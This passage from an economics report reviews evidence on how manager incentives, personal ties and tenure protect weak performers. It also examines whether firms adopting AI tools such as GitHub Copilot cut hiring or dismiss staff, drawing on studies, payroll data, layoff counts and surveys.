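The effect of a connection to the manager on a picker's speed was about as strong late in the fixed-wage period as early in it, so it didn't fade as the season went on. Meaningless connections, such as having the same first initial as the manager, had no effect in either period. If pickers had been working harder to please managers who were their friends, the effect should have grown when the managers' pay came to depend on the pickers' speed, but it didn't. Most likely, managers gave their friends better rows and quicker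 service. This seems to have put other pickers at a disadvantage, because a connection had a smaller effect when more people had one. It raised a picker's speed by 13% when a quarter of the pickers on the field were connected, by 4% when three-quarters were, and not at all when everyone was.

The researchers' model shows why a bonus would have this effect. Suppose a manager has time to help only one of two pickers, a slow friend or a fast stranger, and help adds more to the output of someone who works harder. In a simplified form of the model, the manager helps the friend if

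(b/2 + σ) × e(F) > (b/2) × e(S)

Here e(F) and e(S) are the friend's and the stranger's effort, b is the bonus per kilogram of average output, and σ (sigma) is how much the manager values each extra kilogram the friend gets paid for. The bonus is halved because each picker counts for half of the average. On a fixed wage, b and the right-hand side are both zero, so the manager helps the friend, however slow the friend is. If the stranger works twice as hard as the friend, the manager switches to helping the stranger once b is more than twice σ.

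*Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace* (2009), the final version of the study by Bandiera and colleagues, reports that managers on fixed wages favoured workers they were connected to, whatever their ability, while managers on a bonus focused on the most able pickers, connected or not. A summary of that version in Innovation Growth Lab's *Submit trial* adds that slow pickers with a connected manager did worse after the bonus began than before.

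### Who kept their place in the fields

Field managers decided which pickers to help, but the general manager, who also received the bonus, decided who picked. *Incentives for Managers and Inequality Among Workers* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2006) followed 197 pickers who were available for work both before and after the bonus was introduced. Average productivity rose by 21%, after adjusting for field conditions and experience. The general manager gave the slowest pickers less work, and 67 of the 197 never picked again. The paper classifies these 67 as "fired", though they stayed on the farm and on any given day either did other jobs, such as weeding, or had no work. In the 2004 season, when managers were on fixed wages throughout, everyone who picked in the first half also picked in the second.

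The 67 had been slower than the rest before the bonus, so the general manager could have identified the slow pickers much earlier, but on a fixed wage he had little reason to act on that information. His choice of workers affected the farm's productivity more than the field managers' help did. The researchers estimate that productivity would have risen by between 7.5% and 11.1% if he had kept choosing the same people, compared with an actual rise of 25% before any adjustment.

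Some of the 67 would have lost their place even if he had been no stricter. The amount of fruit was fixed, so when people picked faster, the farm needed 29% fewer pickers on an average field.

Connections don't seem to have affected who lost their place. After the bonus began, the chance that the general manager chose a worker to pick changed no differently for connected and unconnected workers. This is a weak test, because about 85% of the picking records are for people connected to at least one field manager, and field managers had no say in the choice. The experiment is good evidence that a bonus can stop managers from favouring friends and can lead a boss to drop slow workers, but not that it can lead a boss to drop a friend.

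The effect of a bonus also depends on what it rewards. This one rewarded average output, which gives a manager a reason to drop anyone below the average, even someone whose work is worth more than their pay. Suppose three pickers manage 12, 10 and 5 kilograms an hour. If the slowest leaves, the average rises from 9 to 11, but the total falls from 27 to 22. The sales managers in Benson's study had targets for total sales, and some of them kept poor salespeople because losing them would have lowered the total.

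### New chief executives

Protection can also end when someone new takes over, though Hadlock and colleagues had too few cases to show this clearly. Guenzel, Hamilton and Malmendier (2023) studied the question on a larger scale in *CEO Social Preferences and Layoffs*, using more than 12,000 layoff announcements by American public companies between 2002 and early 2020.

Companies often replace their chief executive because they are in trouble, in which case they might have cut jobs anyway. Guenzel and colleagues therefore looked at 111 chief executives who died or left because of illness, and compared their companies with others in the same industry. Before the change, the two groups were about equally likely to make layoffs. In the following year, layoffs became more common at the companies with a new chief executive, and stayed more common afterwards. When these new chief executives announced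 layoffs, their companies' shares rose by an average of 2.6%, while shares in the comparison companies fell slightly.

The researchers argue that the previous chief executives, who had served an average of seven years, had grown attached to their staff and avoided cuts that shareholders would have welcomed. But a new chief executive also has no past hiring decisions to defend and can blame the predecessor for the cuts, which could produce the same pattern even if the predecessor had no attachment to staff.

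The results on chief executives' time in the job support the researchers' explanation better. In a typical year, 13% of companies made a substantial layoff. Within the same company, the chance was about 1.5 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 11%, when the chief executive had been in the job for 11 years rather than three. The reduction was larger for the people a chief executive is most likely to know, at 24% for layoffs of white-collar staff and 21% for layoffs in the headquarters city. The effect of time in the job was also about twice as strong when the company's industry was in distress, which is when losing a job hurts most.

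Tenure may affect layoffs for reasons other than long-serving chief executives' power to resist shareholders. Guenzel and colleagues found that the effect of tenure remained after they accounted for the share of directors who had joined the board during the chief executive's time in charge. The effect was also about the same whether or not the company's rules made a chief executive hard to remove. Chief executives promoted from within were 20% to 30% less likely to make layoffs than outsiders, though data on when they joined the company were missing for more than two-thirds of the sample.

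The researchers infer ties from time in the job rather than observing them directly. Their data include how many people a company laid off, but not whether the chief executive had met any of them.

They also tried to measure how much layoffs harm the person who makes them. In an older sample of 1,131 chief executives, those who had laid people off while their industry was in distress had a higher death rate in later life, about the rate expected of people nearly two years older. Layoffs in ordinary times had no such effect. Adjusting for the company's worst six months on the stock market, to account for the other stresses of running a failing company, barely changed the estimate. Only about one in nine of these chief executives had made such a layoff, so the estimate depends on roughly 125 people, but it suggests that m can be large even for people whose job is to make these decisions.

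### Local managers and small firms

Managers may also protect workers near their own homes. Yonker's *Do Local Managers Give Labor An Edge?* (2013) compares local managers, who work in their native area, with other managers in the same industry. When the industry was in distress, the local managers were 33% less likely to lay people off. When they did make cuts, they tended to spare sites near their homes. Their companies paid for this by spending cash, investing less and selling assets.

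Only local managers with weaker incentives behaved this way, which matches the result from the fruit farm. Here, however, nobody set managers' pay by experiment, so a company that dislikes layoffs may choose both a local manager and pay that depends little on profit. Yonker found no direct evidence that sparing workers reduced these companies' performance or value, but the share price reactions in Guenzel and colleagues' data suggest that shareholders lose something. In either case, the protection probably extends beyond the manager's friends to many people the manager has never met.

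Managers may also be more willing to lay people off when those people will have more support afterwards. Keum and Meier (2020), cited by Guenzel and colleagues, found that companies cut more jobs after American states made unemployment insurance more generous, especially if the chief executive had been promoted from within. This fits the idea that managers hold back partly out of concern for the people they would dismiss. But Keum and Meier measured changes in total headcount, which Guenzel and colleagues show is a poor guide to layoffs.

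The owner of a small firm often knows everyone on the payroll, which should make dismissals harder, but also pays the full cost of keeping a weak worker, which should make dismissals more likely. Accounts from about 250,000 firms in twelve European Union countries between 2010 and 2019 suggest that the first effect is stronger. Small and medium-sized firms (roughly, those with fewer than 250 employees) were less likely than large ones to cut jobs, and a fall in performance increased that likelihood less for them than for large firms.

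This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the figures count any year-on-year fall in the number of employees as a layoff. A firm of five people can easily go a year without anyone leaving, but a firm of 5,000 can't, so small firms would look more loyal even if their owners felt no loyalty to their staff. Small firms' weaker response to bad results is better evidence, since this counting problem affects it less. But that response could also arise because each person in a small firm may do work that nobody else there can do, and the accounts contain no information about ties. Employment law is unlikely to explain the difference, at least in Germany, where the Protection Against Dismissal Act generally exempts the smallest workplaces.

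### How protection ends while output stays the same

A small change to the retention condition shows how the manager's pay and the manager's identity can each matter. Let h be the share of the firm's loss that the manager personally bears. A manager then keeps a worker who costs the firm more than they bring in if

m ≥ h × (w − v − s − f)

For the slower clerk at the insurance office, the loss in brackets is 5 a year. A manager who bears a tenth of it loses 0.5 a year, and would give up 2 a year to avoid firing the clerk, so the manager keeps the clerk. If a new bonus scheme raises the manager's share to half, keeping the clerk costs the manager 2.5 a year, so the manager fires the clerk. A new manager who doesn't mind firing the clerk has an m of zero and would do so under either scheme, though the clerk settles 80 claims a week throughout.

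An owner who runs the firm bears the whole loss, so h is 1, and the owner keeps the clerk only if willing to give up at least 5 to do so. Where a board watches the chief executive closely, h is probably higher, which may be why Hadlock and colleagues found less protection for connected division managers at such companies. Rewarding managers for meeting AI-use targets, discussed later, would also change what they lose by protecting someone.

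A worker can therefore lose protection even when their own results haven't changed. Workers can also gain protection, since a new manager may bring new friendships, and a firm that stops paying managers for results gives them more room to be lenient.

### From fruit picking to office work

The farm recorded every picker's output electronically throughout the season, but managers favoured their friends until their own pay depended on the figures. Wu's consultants had billing records nearly as clear, and social talk still seemed to protect them.

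A bonus would probably do less to stop favouritism in most offices. Much office work has no equivalent of kilograms per hour, so the employer relies on ratings, and a manager whose bonus depends on the team's ratings can rate a friend more highly. Bandiera and colleagues point out that the managers in their study could not do this. The pickers could also see who got the best rows, and the researchers expect favouritism to be stronger where managers can hide it.

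The farm also lost unusually little by dropping a picker. The general manager had more pickers living on the farm than he needed, and he had promised none of them daily work. In the retention condition, f was therefore close to zero, and so was s, because each picker worked alone and nobody else's output depended on them. An office worker may have a notice period, severance pay and colleagues who rely on them. A bonus of the same size would therefore probably lead to fewer job losses in an office than on the farm, where a third of the pickers lost their place.

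Ties may also be more useful in an office than in fruit picking, which is so simple that a manager gained little from knowing a picker well. Bandiera and colleagues cite research showing that better communication between managers and workers improved performance on steel finishing lines, where the work involves solving problems. In jobs like that, a manager on a bonus has a good reason to rely on people they know, and some of the protection would survive because it serves the firm.

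The students' friendships also differed from office friendships. Living together probably made them stronger, but the students knew one another for only one season. Office friendships can develop over many years, and Guenzel and colleagues' results suggest that managers become more reluctant to make layoffs as those friendships grow.

The effect probably has the same direction in offices, since Yonker found the same pattern in ordinary companies, but none of these studies measures how much a bonus would weaken protection there.

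## Do firms that adopt AI dismiss existing staff or hire fewer people?

Workplace ties, tenure and a lenient manager protect people who already have a job. An employer that needs less work done can keep its current staff and not replace those who leave, so that applicants bear the loss. When a firm adopts AI, a weak performer's job security depends a good deal on whether the firm dismisses staff or hires fewer people.

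Earlier automation sometimes displaced existing workers and sometimes harmed new entrants instead. Bessen and co-authors found that automation at Dutch firms displaced existing workers. Dauth and co-authors found that when German industry installed robots, the harm fell on young people entering the labour market. Dismissal law can't fully explain the difference, because it is strict in both countries. In the United States, Feigenbaum and Gross studied AT&T's replacement of telephone operators with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940. Ten years later, the women who had been operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work, while later generations of young women found other jobs.

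### A coding assistant at 5,414 firms

The best evidence on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or code) concerns technical staff. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) examines GitHub Copilot, an assistant that answers questions about code and suggests new code as a programmer types. The data cover 5,414 mostly large firms, which employ 38% of American programmers. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

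Unlike typical firms, those that bought Copilot had hired heavily in the technology boom of 2021 and cut back sharply in 2022, before Copilot for businesses went on sale. Raymond and Dillon show that the boom and its end distort comparisons of these firms with others before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Such a comparison gives a 10.1% fall in technical hiring but a 6.7% rise in technical headcount, so AI can appear to destroy or create jobs depending on the measure.

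To get around this, the researchers used the dates of contract reviews. All the firms already stored and checked their code on GitHub, and they met its sales staff regularly to review their contracts. Lawyers, security staff and buyers at a large firm have to approve new software, and a scheduled review brings them together. GitHub had set the dates of the next reviews before it launched Copilot in January 2023, so firms with early reviews tended to buy Copilot sooner for reasons unrelated to their need for staff. The review date therefore serves as an instrument, like the search tool in Wu's study of consultants.

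A year after its review, a firm was 19 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than if it had not yet been reviewed, and it hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Only about one in five of the reviewed firms had bought Copilot because of the review. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, those firms must account for the whole drop. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at those firms fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. This estimate is rough, with a 95% range from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% drop across all reviewed firms is more certain, but only just distinguishable from zero.

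Separations, which include quits as well as layoffs and dismissals, did not clearly change. They were 2.9% higher after a review, which could easily be chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. But that 12% is an average over all the reviewed firms, and the review did not affect whether most of them bought Copilot. Scaled up in the same way as the hiring figure, it would allow a rise of roughly three-quarters at the firms that bought Copilot because of the review. A fall in quits could also have offset a rise in layoffs. So the study found no sign that Copilot led firms to dismiss people, but it could have missed a moderate number of dismissals.

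Other explanations for the hiring drop look weak. Reviews that took place before Copilot existed had no effect on hiring. Firms also kept hiring accountants at the usual rate after a review, which would be unlikely in a general hiring freeze.

### Which jobs firms stopped filling

Firms hired fewer junior people for jobs that consist largely of writing code. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to score descriptions of jobs that began before Copilot's launch, and found that coding made up 47% of a software engineer's duties but 7% of a systems engineer's. Firms that bought Copilot because of a review hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers. Hiring of experienced software engineers and of systems engineers did not clearly fall.

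In experiments, AI assistants raise the output of novices most, but this may not make novices' jobs any safer, because an employer who can get more code from each novice may need fewer of them. Raymond and Dillon also point out that a junior programmer's tasks are easy to specify and check separately, so an assistant can take them over, whereas an experienced engineer's coding is tied to design decisions and responsibility to other teams.

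Firms also became choosier about experienced software engineers. They hired 13% fewer from outside in the third and fourth quarters after a review, while the number of posts they filled internally did not clearly change. The new hires had about 1.3 more years of experience on average, and the share with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points. Raymond and Dillon take this as a sign that AI assistants make knowledge of a particular firm more valuable, which would favour long-serving staff. Another possible explanation is that firms could be more selective because they were hiring fewer people.

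### Why hiring falls first

The retention condition, v + s + f + m ≥ w, helps to explain why firms would stop hiring before they start dismissing. The costs of dismissal to the firm (f) and to the manager (m) protect existing workers but not applicants, and the firm also has to pay to recruit and train anyone new. If c is the yearly equivalent of recruiting and training costs, the firm hires only if

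v + s ≥ w + c

Between these two thresholds, the firm neither hires nor dismisses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clerk's wage at the insurance office is 100 a year, c is 5, f is 3 and m is 10. The firm hires a clerk who would add at least 105, and the manager keeps anyone who adds at least 87. If new software lowers what a typical clerk adds from 110 to 95, because there are fewer claims left for people to settle, the firm stops hiring and nobody loses their job. If it lowers the figure to 80, the manager starts dismissing people. (Here f is lower than the 5 used earlier, because a firm whose software has taken over the work doesn't need to pay for a replacement.)

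A weak performer is closer to the lower threshold than a typical colleague is. The slower clerk, who adds 90 in claims and answers together, would fall below it after a drop of only 4. A few such people could lose their jobs without visibly changing a firm's total separations, which is one reason the studies in this section provide little evidence about underperformers. The researchers also could not see how well the people who left had been performing, or whom they knew.

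Freelancers have even less protection than applicants because a client can stop sending them work at almost no cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Other research found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

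Ordinary turnover also lets a firm shrink easily without layoffs. The average firm in the Copilot study had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, or about 212 a year. It could have cut its technical staff by a tenth in one year by hiring about two-fifths fewer people, as long as the usual number kept leaving. Hiring actually fell by 7.6% after a review, which comes to about 16 fewer hires a year, or 2% of the technical staff.

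Shrinking by not replacing people who leave works less well when few people quit. Among firms in the study that never bought Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. With fewer vacancies elsewhere, people tend to stay where they are, and a firm that wants to shrink has to push more of them out. Losing a job is also worse when there are fewer vacancies, especially for someone with a weak record. Most of this hiring slowdown may have had nothing to do with AI. Raymond and Dillon roughly estimate that Copilot accounts for between 10% and 51% of the fall in technical hiring from 2022 to 2024, depending on how many firms they assume it affected in the same way.

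### Small firms in Denmark

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), by researchers at Denmark's central bank, found the same pattern across a much wider range of jobs. The researchers combined an official survey of firms' technology use with a register of every wage payment in the country. For each firm that first reported using AI in 2023, they measured how far employment had since departed from its 2021–2022 trend. They compared these gaps with those of firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

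Employment at the adopters was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025, relative to the other firms. The entire decline came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent staff, where employment ended up about 15% below trend. Reduced hiring, not separations, drove the decline, and the number of workers with under two years' tenure fell by roughly a quarter relative to trend. Employment fell 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7% in other occupations.

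Larger adopters kept their total headcount on trend but shifted employment out of exposed occupations. They may have moved people to other work or hired for different jobs when people left.

Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline. Firms choose to adopt AI, often as part of a wider plan that may include growing more slowly. Half of the adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable, so it would be a little odd if AI had already replaced a tenth of their workforce. The method also extends a two-year trend over three more years. If adopters had been growing unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, a return to normal growth would look like an effect of AI. Both groups' close fit to their trends before 2023 was to be expected, because the researchers calculated the trends from those same years.

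Small firms are reluctant to cut jobs, which may explain why these firms shrank by hiring less. Leaving a position unfilled is easier than dismissing someone.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard, also in Denmark, found AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among people early in their careers. This is compatible with the results of Bonin and colleagues, who calculate that adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the employment decline in AI-exposed industries, and that shrinking adopters employ too few people to affect the national total.

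### Young workers in American payroll data

The most widely discussed figures for the United States come from ADP, which handles the pay of one in six workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used ADP's records to compare occupations by how much of the work AI could help with or do. In their August 2026 revision, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

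Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less exposed group. The 19% gap compares these two changes (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so it does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left.

The researchers give several reasons to suspect that AI contributes to the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. Employment of young people has fallen in occupations that rely on knowledge from books and manuals, while employment of experienced people has grown in those that rely more on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring.

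*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revised paper, also lists reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction but now depend more on the exact method. Another reason for caution is that similar relative declines appeared during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, as Meng and Chen (2026) report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*

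A US Census Bureau study by Tucker (2026), which Meng and Chen describe, also found a decline. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12.4% in exposed industries, with up to a quarter of the fall due to interest rate policy. The Stanford lab notes that, after adjustment, some of these trends may have begun before ChatGPT.

### Firms that added senior staff

Employment data by age can't show what happened inside firms that adopted AI, so other researchers have tracked junior and senior jobs within firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the résumés of 65 million American workers and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. Junior employment fell relative to senior employment at the adopters, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* reports that slower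 hiring explained most of the fall.

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) found a more hopeful version of this pattern in 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job advertisements from 41 countries. It compared the foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI with similar branches of other companies. Growing firms adopt AI sooner, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from growth that was already under way. Studying foreign branches reduces this problem because a parent company's decision to adopt is less likely to be a response to conditions at one foreign branch.

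The junior share of the workforce fell at the adopters' branches, mainly because senior employment grew. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior staff grew 6.7% and junior staff fell 3% over five years. Total employment may have grown slightly. These figures don't show whether juniors lost their jobs. A firm that promoted some juniors and left their old posts empty would show the same pattern as one that dismissed them and hired senior people from outside, though only the second would be bad for the juniors.

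Iscenko and Millet (2026), another study covered by the same review, found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in occupations highly exposed to AI had declined at about the same rate since spring 2022, whereas other studies find that juniors are doing worse. Advertisements show whom firms want to hire, not who is leaving, but the result suggests that part of the shortage of junior jobs comes from a general slump in hiring for office work.

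Across these studies, researchers find a drop in hiring more often than a rise in separations. The evidence that AI caused the drop is strongest for junior programmers at large firms. For other jobs, AI is a plausible cause, but firms' growth plans or the weak job market could explain much of the drop.

### What "no effect" can and can't rule out

Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI. On average, executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%.

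Several studies that compare more and less exposed occupations also found no clear difference in overall employment. This may mean that AI had no effect, or that the data were too imprecise to show one. Meng and Chen calculated how much job loss could have gone unnoticed. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI. They reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or roughly 0.36 hours for every hour of use. Meng and Chen asked whether the employment data would have shown the job loss if employers had cut jobs to match all the hours saved.

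If employers had cut jobs in line with all the time AI saved, employment in an occupation would have fallen by about 0.36% for each 1% of working time that people spent using AI. In one of Meng and Chen's two main comparisons, the data were compatible with a fall of up to 0.39%. In the other, they were compatible with a fall of up to 0.45%, where cuts matching the time saved would have meant a fall of 0.35%. Neither comparison shows that the time saved has led to job losses, but neither can rule out that all of it has. Both make it unlikely that each hour of AI use has removed a whole hour of employment, provided the researchers' assumptions hold. The main assumption is that people in more exposed occupations use AI in proportion to the exposure score. Meng and Chen also chose some details of the method after seeing the results.

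Esposito and Zhang's *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) found no link between an industry's exposure to language models and either job creation or job loss up to early 2026. They note that either slow adoption or AI having no effect would produce this result. In their economic model, a sudden gain in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6%, but the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of a percent, because firms have time to expand.

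Their historical figures show how stable totals can hide job losses at established firms. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of almost a million a year.

AI adoption was still shallow in the years these studies cover. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to score how far America's largest listed companies had adopted AI, based on their annual reports. In 2025, 11% had built AI deeply into how they worked and another 10% used it in producing their goods or services, up from a combined 5% in 2022. If AI mostly helped people with occasional tasks, we wouldn't expect many firms to have dismissed staff because of it, and the absence of dismissals is weak evidence of what firms do once they rebuild a whole process around AI.

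### A simulated ban on dismissals

If firms adjust mainly through hiring, laws against dismissal protect incumbents but do little for people looking for work. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, explores this in a computer simulation of a small labour market with 300 people and 25 firms. AI systems apply for jobs alongside the people. A firm adds positions when it expects them to pay, and fills each one with the cheapest applicant who can do the work. It replaces a person with an AI system if

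(w − a) × 12 > F

where w is the person's wage, a is what the AI system costs per period, F is the cost of firing, and the firm looks 12 periods ahead.

In the main version of Fofanah's model, AI systems cost 70% of a human wage, and dismissing someone costs a firm F = 2, or about two periods' pay. At the end, 12.2 fewer people have jobs than in a market without AI. Fofanah then raises F to 8, which is more than any firm could save by replacing someone, so firms stop dismissing people to make way for AI. There are still 5.0 fewer people with jobs, because firms use AI to fill some openings that would otherwise have gone to people. Stopping the dismissals therefore prevents 7.2 of the 12.2 job losses.

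Raising the price of AI while F stays at 2 gives a stranger result:

| Cost of AI relative to a human wage | Positions at all firms | People dismissed | Fall in number of people employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 312 | 22 | 12.2 |
| 80% | 297 | 22 | 20.9 |
| 90% | 290 | 0 | 22.4 |
| 100% | 277 | 0 | 27.7 |

When AI is too expensive for the saving to cover the cost of firing, firms stop dismissing staff, but more people end up without work than when AI is cheap. Cheap AI lets firms lower their prices, sell more and open new positions, some of which go to people. Expensive AI doesn't, but it still takes openings, because the AI systems apply to five firms in each period while a person finds about one. When Fofanah limited the AI systems to one application per period, AI at the full human wage still raised unemployment by almost as much.

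The simulation's numbers are invented, so the sizes of its effects don't apply to real labour markets. The result at equal cost also assumes an endless supply of AI applicants, each able to fill a whole post, and wages that never fall. Customers' response to lower prices affects the results more than any other setting. If lower prices bring in few extra sales, 21.6 people lose out, 13.0 of them through hiring alone, but almost nobody does if they bring in a great many. The simulated workers have no seniority or friends, so the model can't show which existing staff firms dismiss.

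German law limits whom a firm may dismiss, but it doesn't oblige the firm to fill a post when someone retires. Strong protection may even make firms warier of hiring, since each new employee will be expensive to dismiss. The law still helps protect existing employees with low output from dismissal.

### Assistants up to 2025 and agents in 2026

The Copilot study ends in June 2025. In the period it covers, Copilot completed lines of code and answered questions in a chat window, while the programmer stayed in charge of the task. The Danish study covers firms that adopted AI in 2023, mostly chatbots that write text and code, and follows them until late 2025. Only the Stanford payroll data extend to June 2026, and through that month they still showed less hiring of young people and no comparable gap for experienced workers.

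The AI agents of late 2026 work differently, carrying out many steps by themselves and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Firms give such tasks to experienced engineers as well as juniors. Raymond and Dillon expect that agents could deepen the effect they measured or extend it to more senior staff. They also think hiring might recover, because managers may have cut back after expecting more from AI than it delivered, and because firms that train few juniors may later run short of experienced people.

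AI assistants seem to have lowered the value of an extra junior programmer enough to stop firms hiring one but not, as far as anyone has measured, enough to make them dismiss one they already employ. Agents that do much more of a job could lead firms to do both. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) estimates that firms which replaced labour with AI paid 20 to 25 times less for the work, but cautions that total demand for labour could still rise. If AI could do a whole job at a similar saving, severance pay and managers' reluctance would delay dismissals but rarely prevent them. Existing studies can't show how close firms are to that point, and the closest thing to more recent evidence is the layoffs that employers attribute to AI.

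## Who has lost jobs in the layoffs that employers attribute to AI?

News stories about AI layoffs mostly rely on a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 announced job cuts in the United States in November 2026. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, or 28%. From January to November they named it for 142,393 of 692,510 cuts, about 21%, up from 54,694 cuts in the same months of 2025. Employers have named AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023, when the firm began listing it as a separate reason.

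These figures count announced cuts, which may happen years later or never. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, advises caution because the count doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Puri (2026), in *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements*, puts the company's planned reductions at 7,000, which would be a third of November's AI figure if Challenger counted them all under AI. A few plans like that can greatly change the monthly figure, which was 38,579 in May and 1,265 in October.

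Challenger's count also misses most layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. At that rate there would be about 21 million in eleven months. Challenger's total is roughly 3% of that, and the cuts attributed to AI are 0.7%. Many of the 21 million would be firings for cause or the end of short-lived jobs, so AI's share of permanent corporate layoffs is probably higher than 0.7%. Still, with shares this small, AI layoffs can fill the news while few people file for unemployment benefits. On the day Challenger published its November figures, the government reported 181,000 new claims for the week, the fewest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

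### How Challenger decides that AI was the reason

Challenger, Gray & Christmas sorts job cuts by the reason the employer gives, so its count of AI layoffs depends heavily on the employer's wording. In July, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for that month, the payments company Visa announced a 7% reduction and linked it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger counted those cuts as AI.

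The other case was Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx that eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting new software. The nurses did utilisation review, checking whether patients' care was necessary. Their union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. The software's maker advertises AI tools, but the hospital did not make clear which product it was using, so Challenger filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". That category included 20,219 cuts in 2025, more than a third of the number filed under AI that year.

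Montefiore also had a reason not to mention AI, because its new union contract would require it to meet union leaders if it replaced staff with AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says that naming AI can please investors but put off employees and job applicants, and he expects companies to choose their words more carefully as governments start to regulate. The count could therefore be too high in some months and too low in others, depending on which audience employers care about more.

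### Workers' own accounts

Laid-off workers rarely blame AI. The polling firm Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to describe the main reason in their own words. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell, 2026) reports that 1% named AI or automation. Gallup surveyed a randomly recruited panel in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). About 660 of the respondents had been laid off, so the 1% is around seven people.

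This 1% should be compared with Challenger's figure for 2025, not its 21% for 2026, because four-fifths of Gallup's laid-off respondents had lost their jobs in the year before the survey, and most of that year was 2025. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers named AI for 4.7% of announced cuts. The remaining gap could exist because most layoffs are never publicly announced, or because some firms cited AI to investors and restructuring to staff. James and Pendell similarly note that many workers cited restructuring, cost-cutting or the loss of their role, and that AI may have influenced those decisions without anyone telling them.

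Dixon (2026), in *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, reports a survey of 1,250 employed Americans that the polling company YouGov ran for him in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. That is a share of all workers, whereas Gallup's 1% is a share of people who had been laid off. Roughly 160 million Americans have jobs, so Dixon's figure would imply nearly five million job losses, about 26 times the number of AI cuts that Challenger had counted by July.

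Some of that difference could be real, since small firms seldom announce layoffs. But 3% of 1,250 is only about 38 people, so a few mistaken answers could change the figure a lot. If one respondent in fifty misread the question or guessed wrongly, that would account for two-thirds of the 3%. Dixon notes that workers can't be sure whether AI was to blame, and that his respondents had chosen to join YouGov's panel. The 3% could also be too low, because his sample had no unemployed people and so missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and hadn't found another.

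Dixon, a sociologist who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few people reported losing a job. More people reported gains. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion or advancement.

Workers also seem more likely to attribute a job loss to AI when the question lets them name it as a partial cause. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reports a 2025 survey of 139 people who had lost jobs, in which 3.9% said AI had replaced their role and 9.3% said it had reduced the need for their role. Another 14% weren't sure. These shares are very rough because there were so few respondents, but they suggest that Gallup's question about the main reason would miss some people who thought AI had contributed.

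Second-hand reports are much more common. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Dozens of people may know the same laid-off person, so this figure is a poor measure of how many people have lost jobs, though it may be a good measure of how worried young people are.

### Who was laid off

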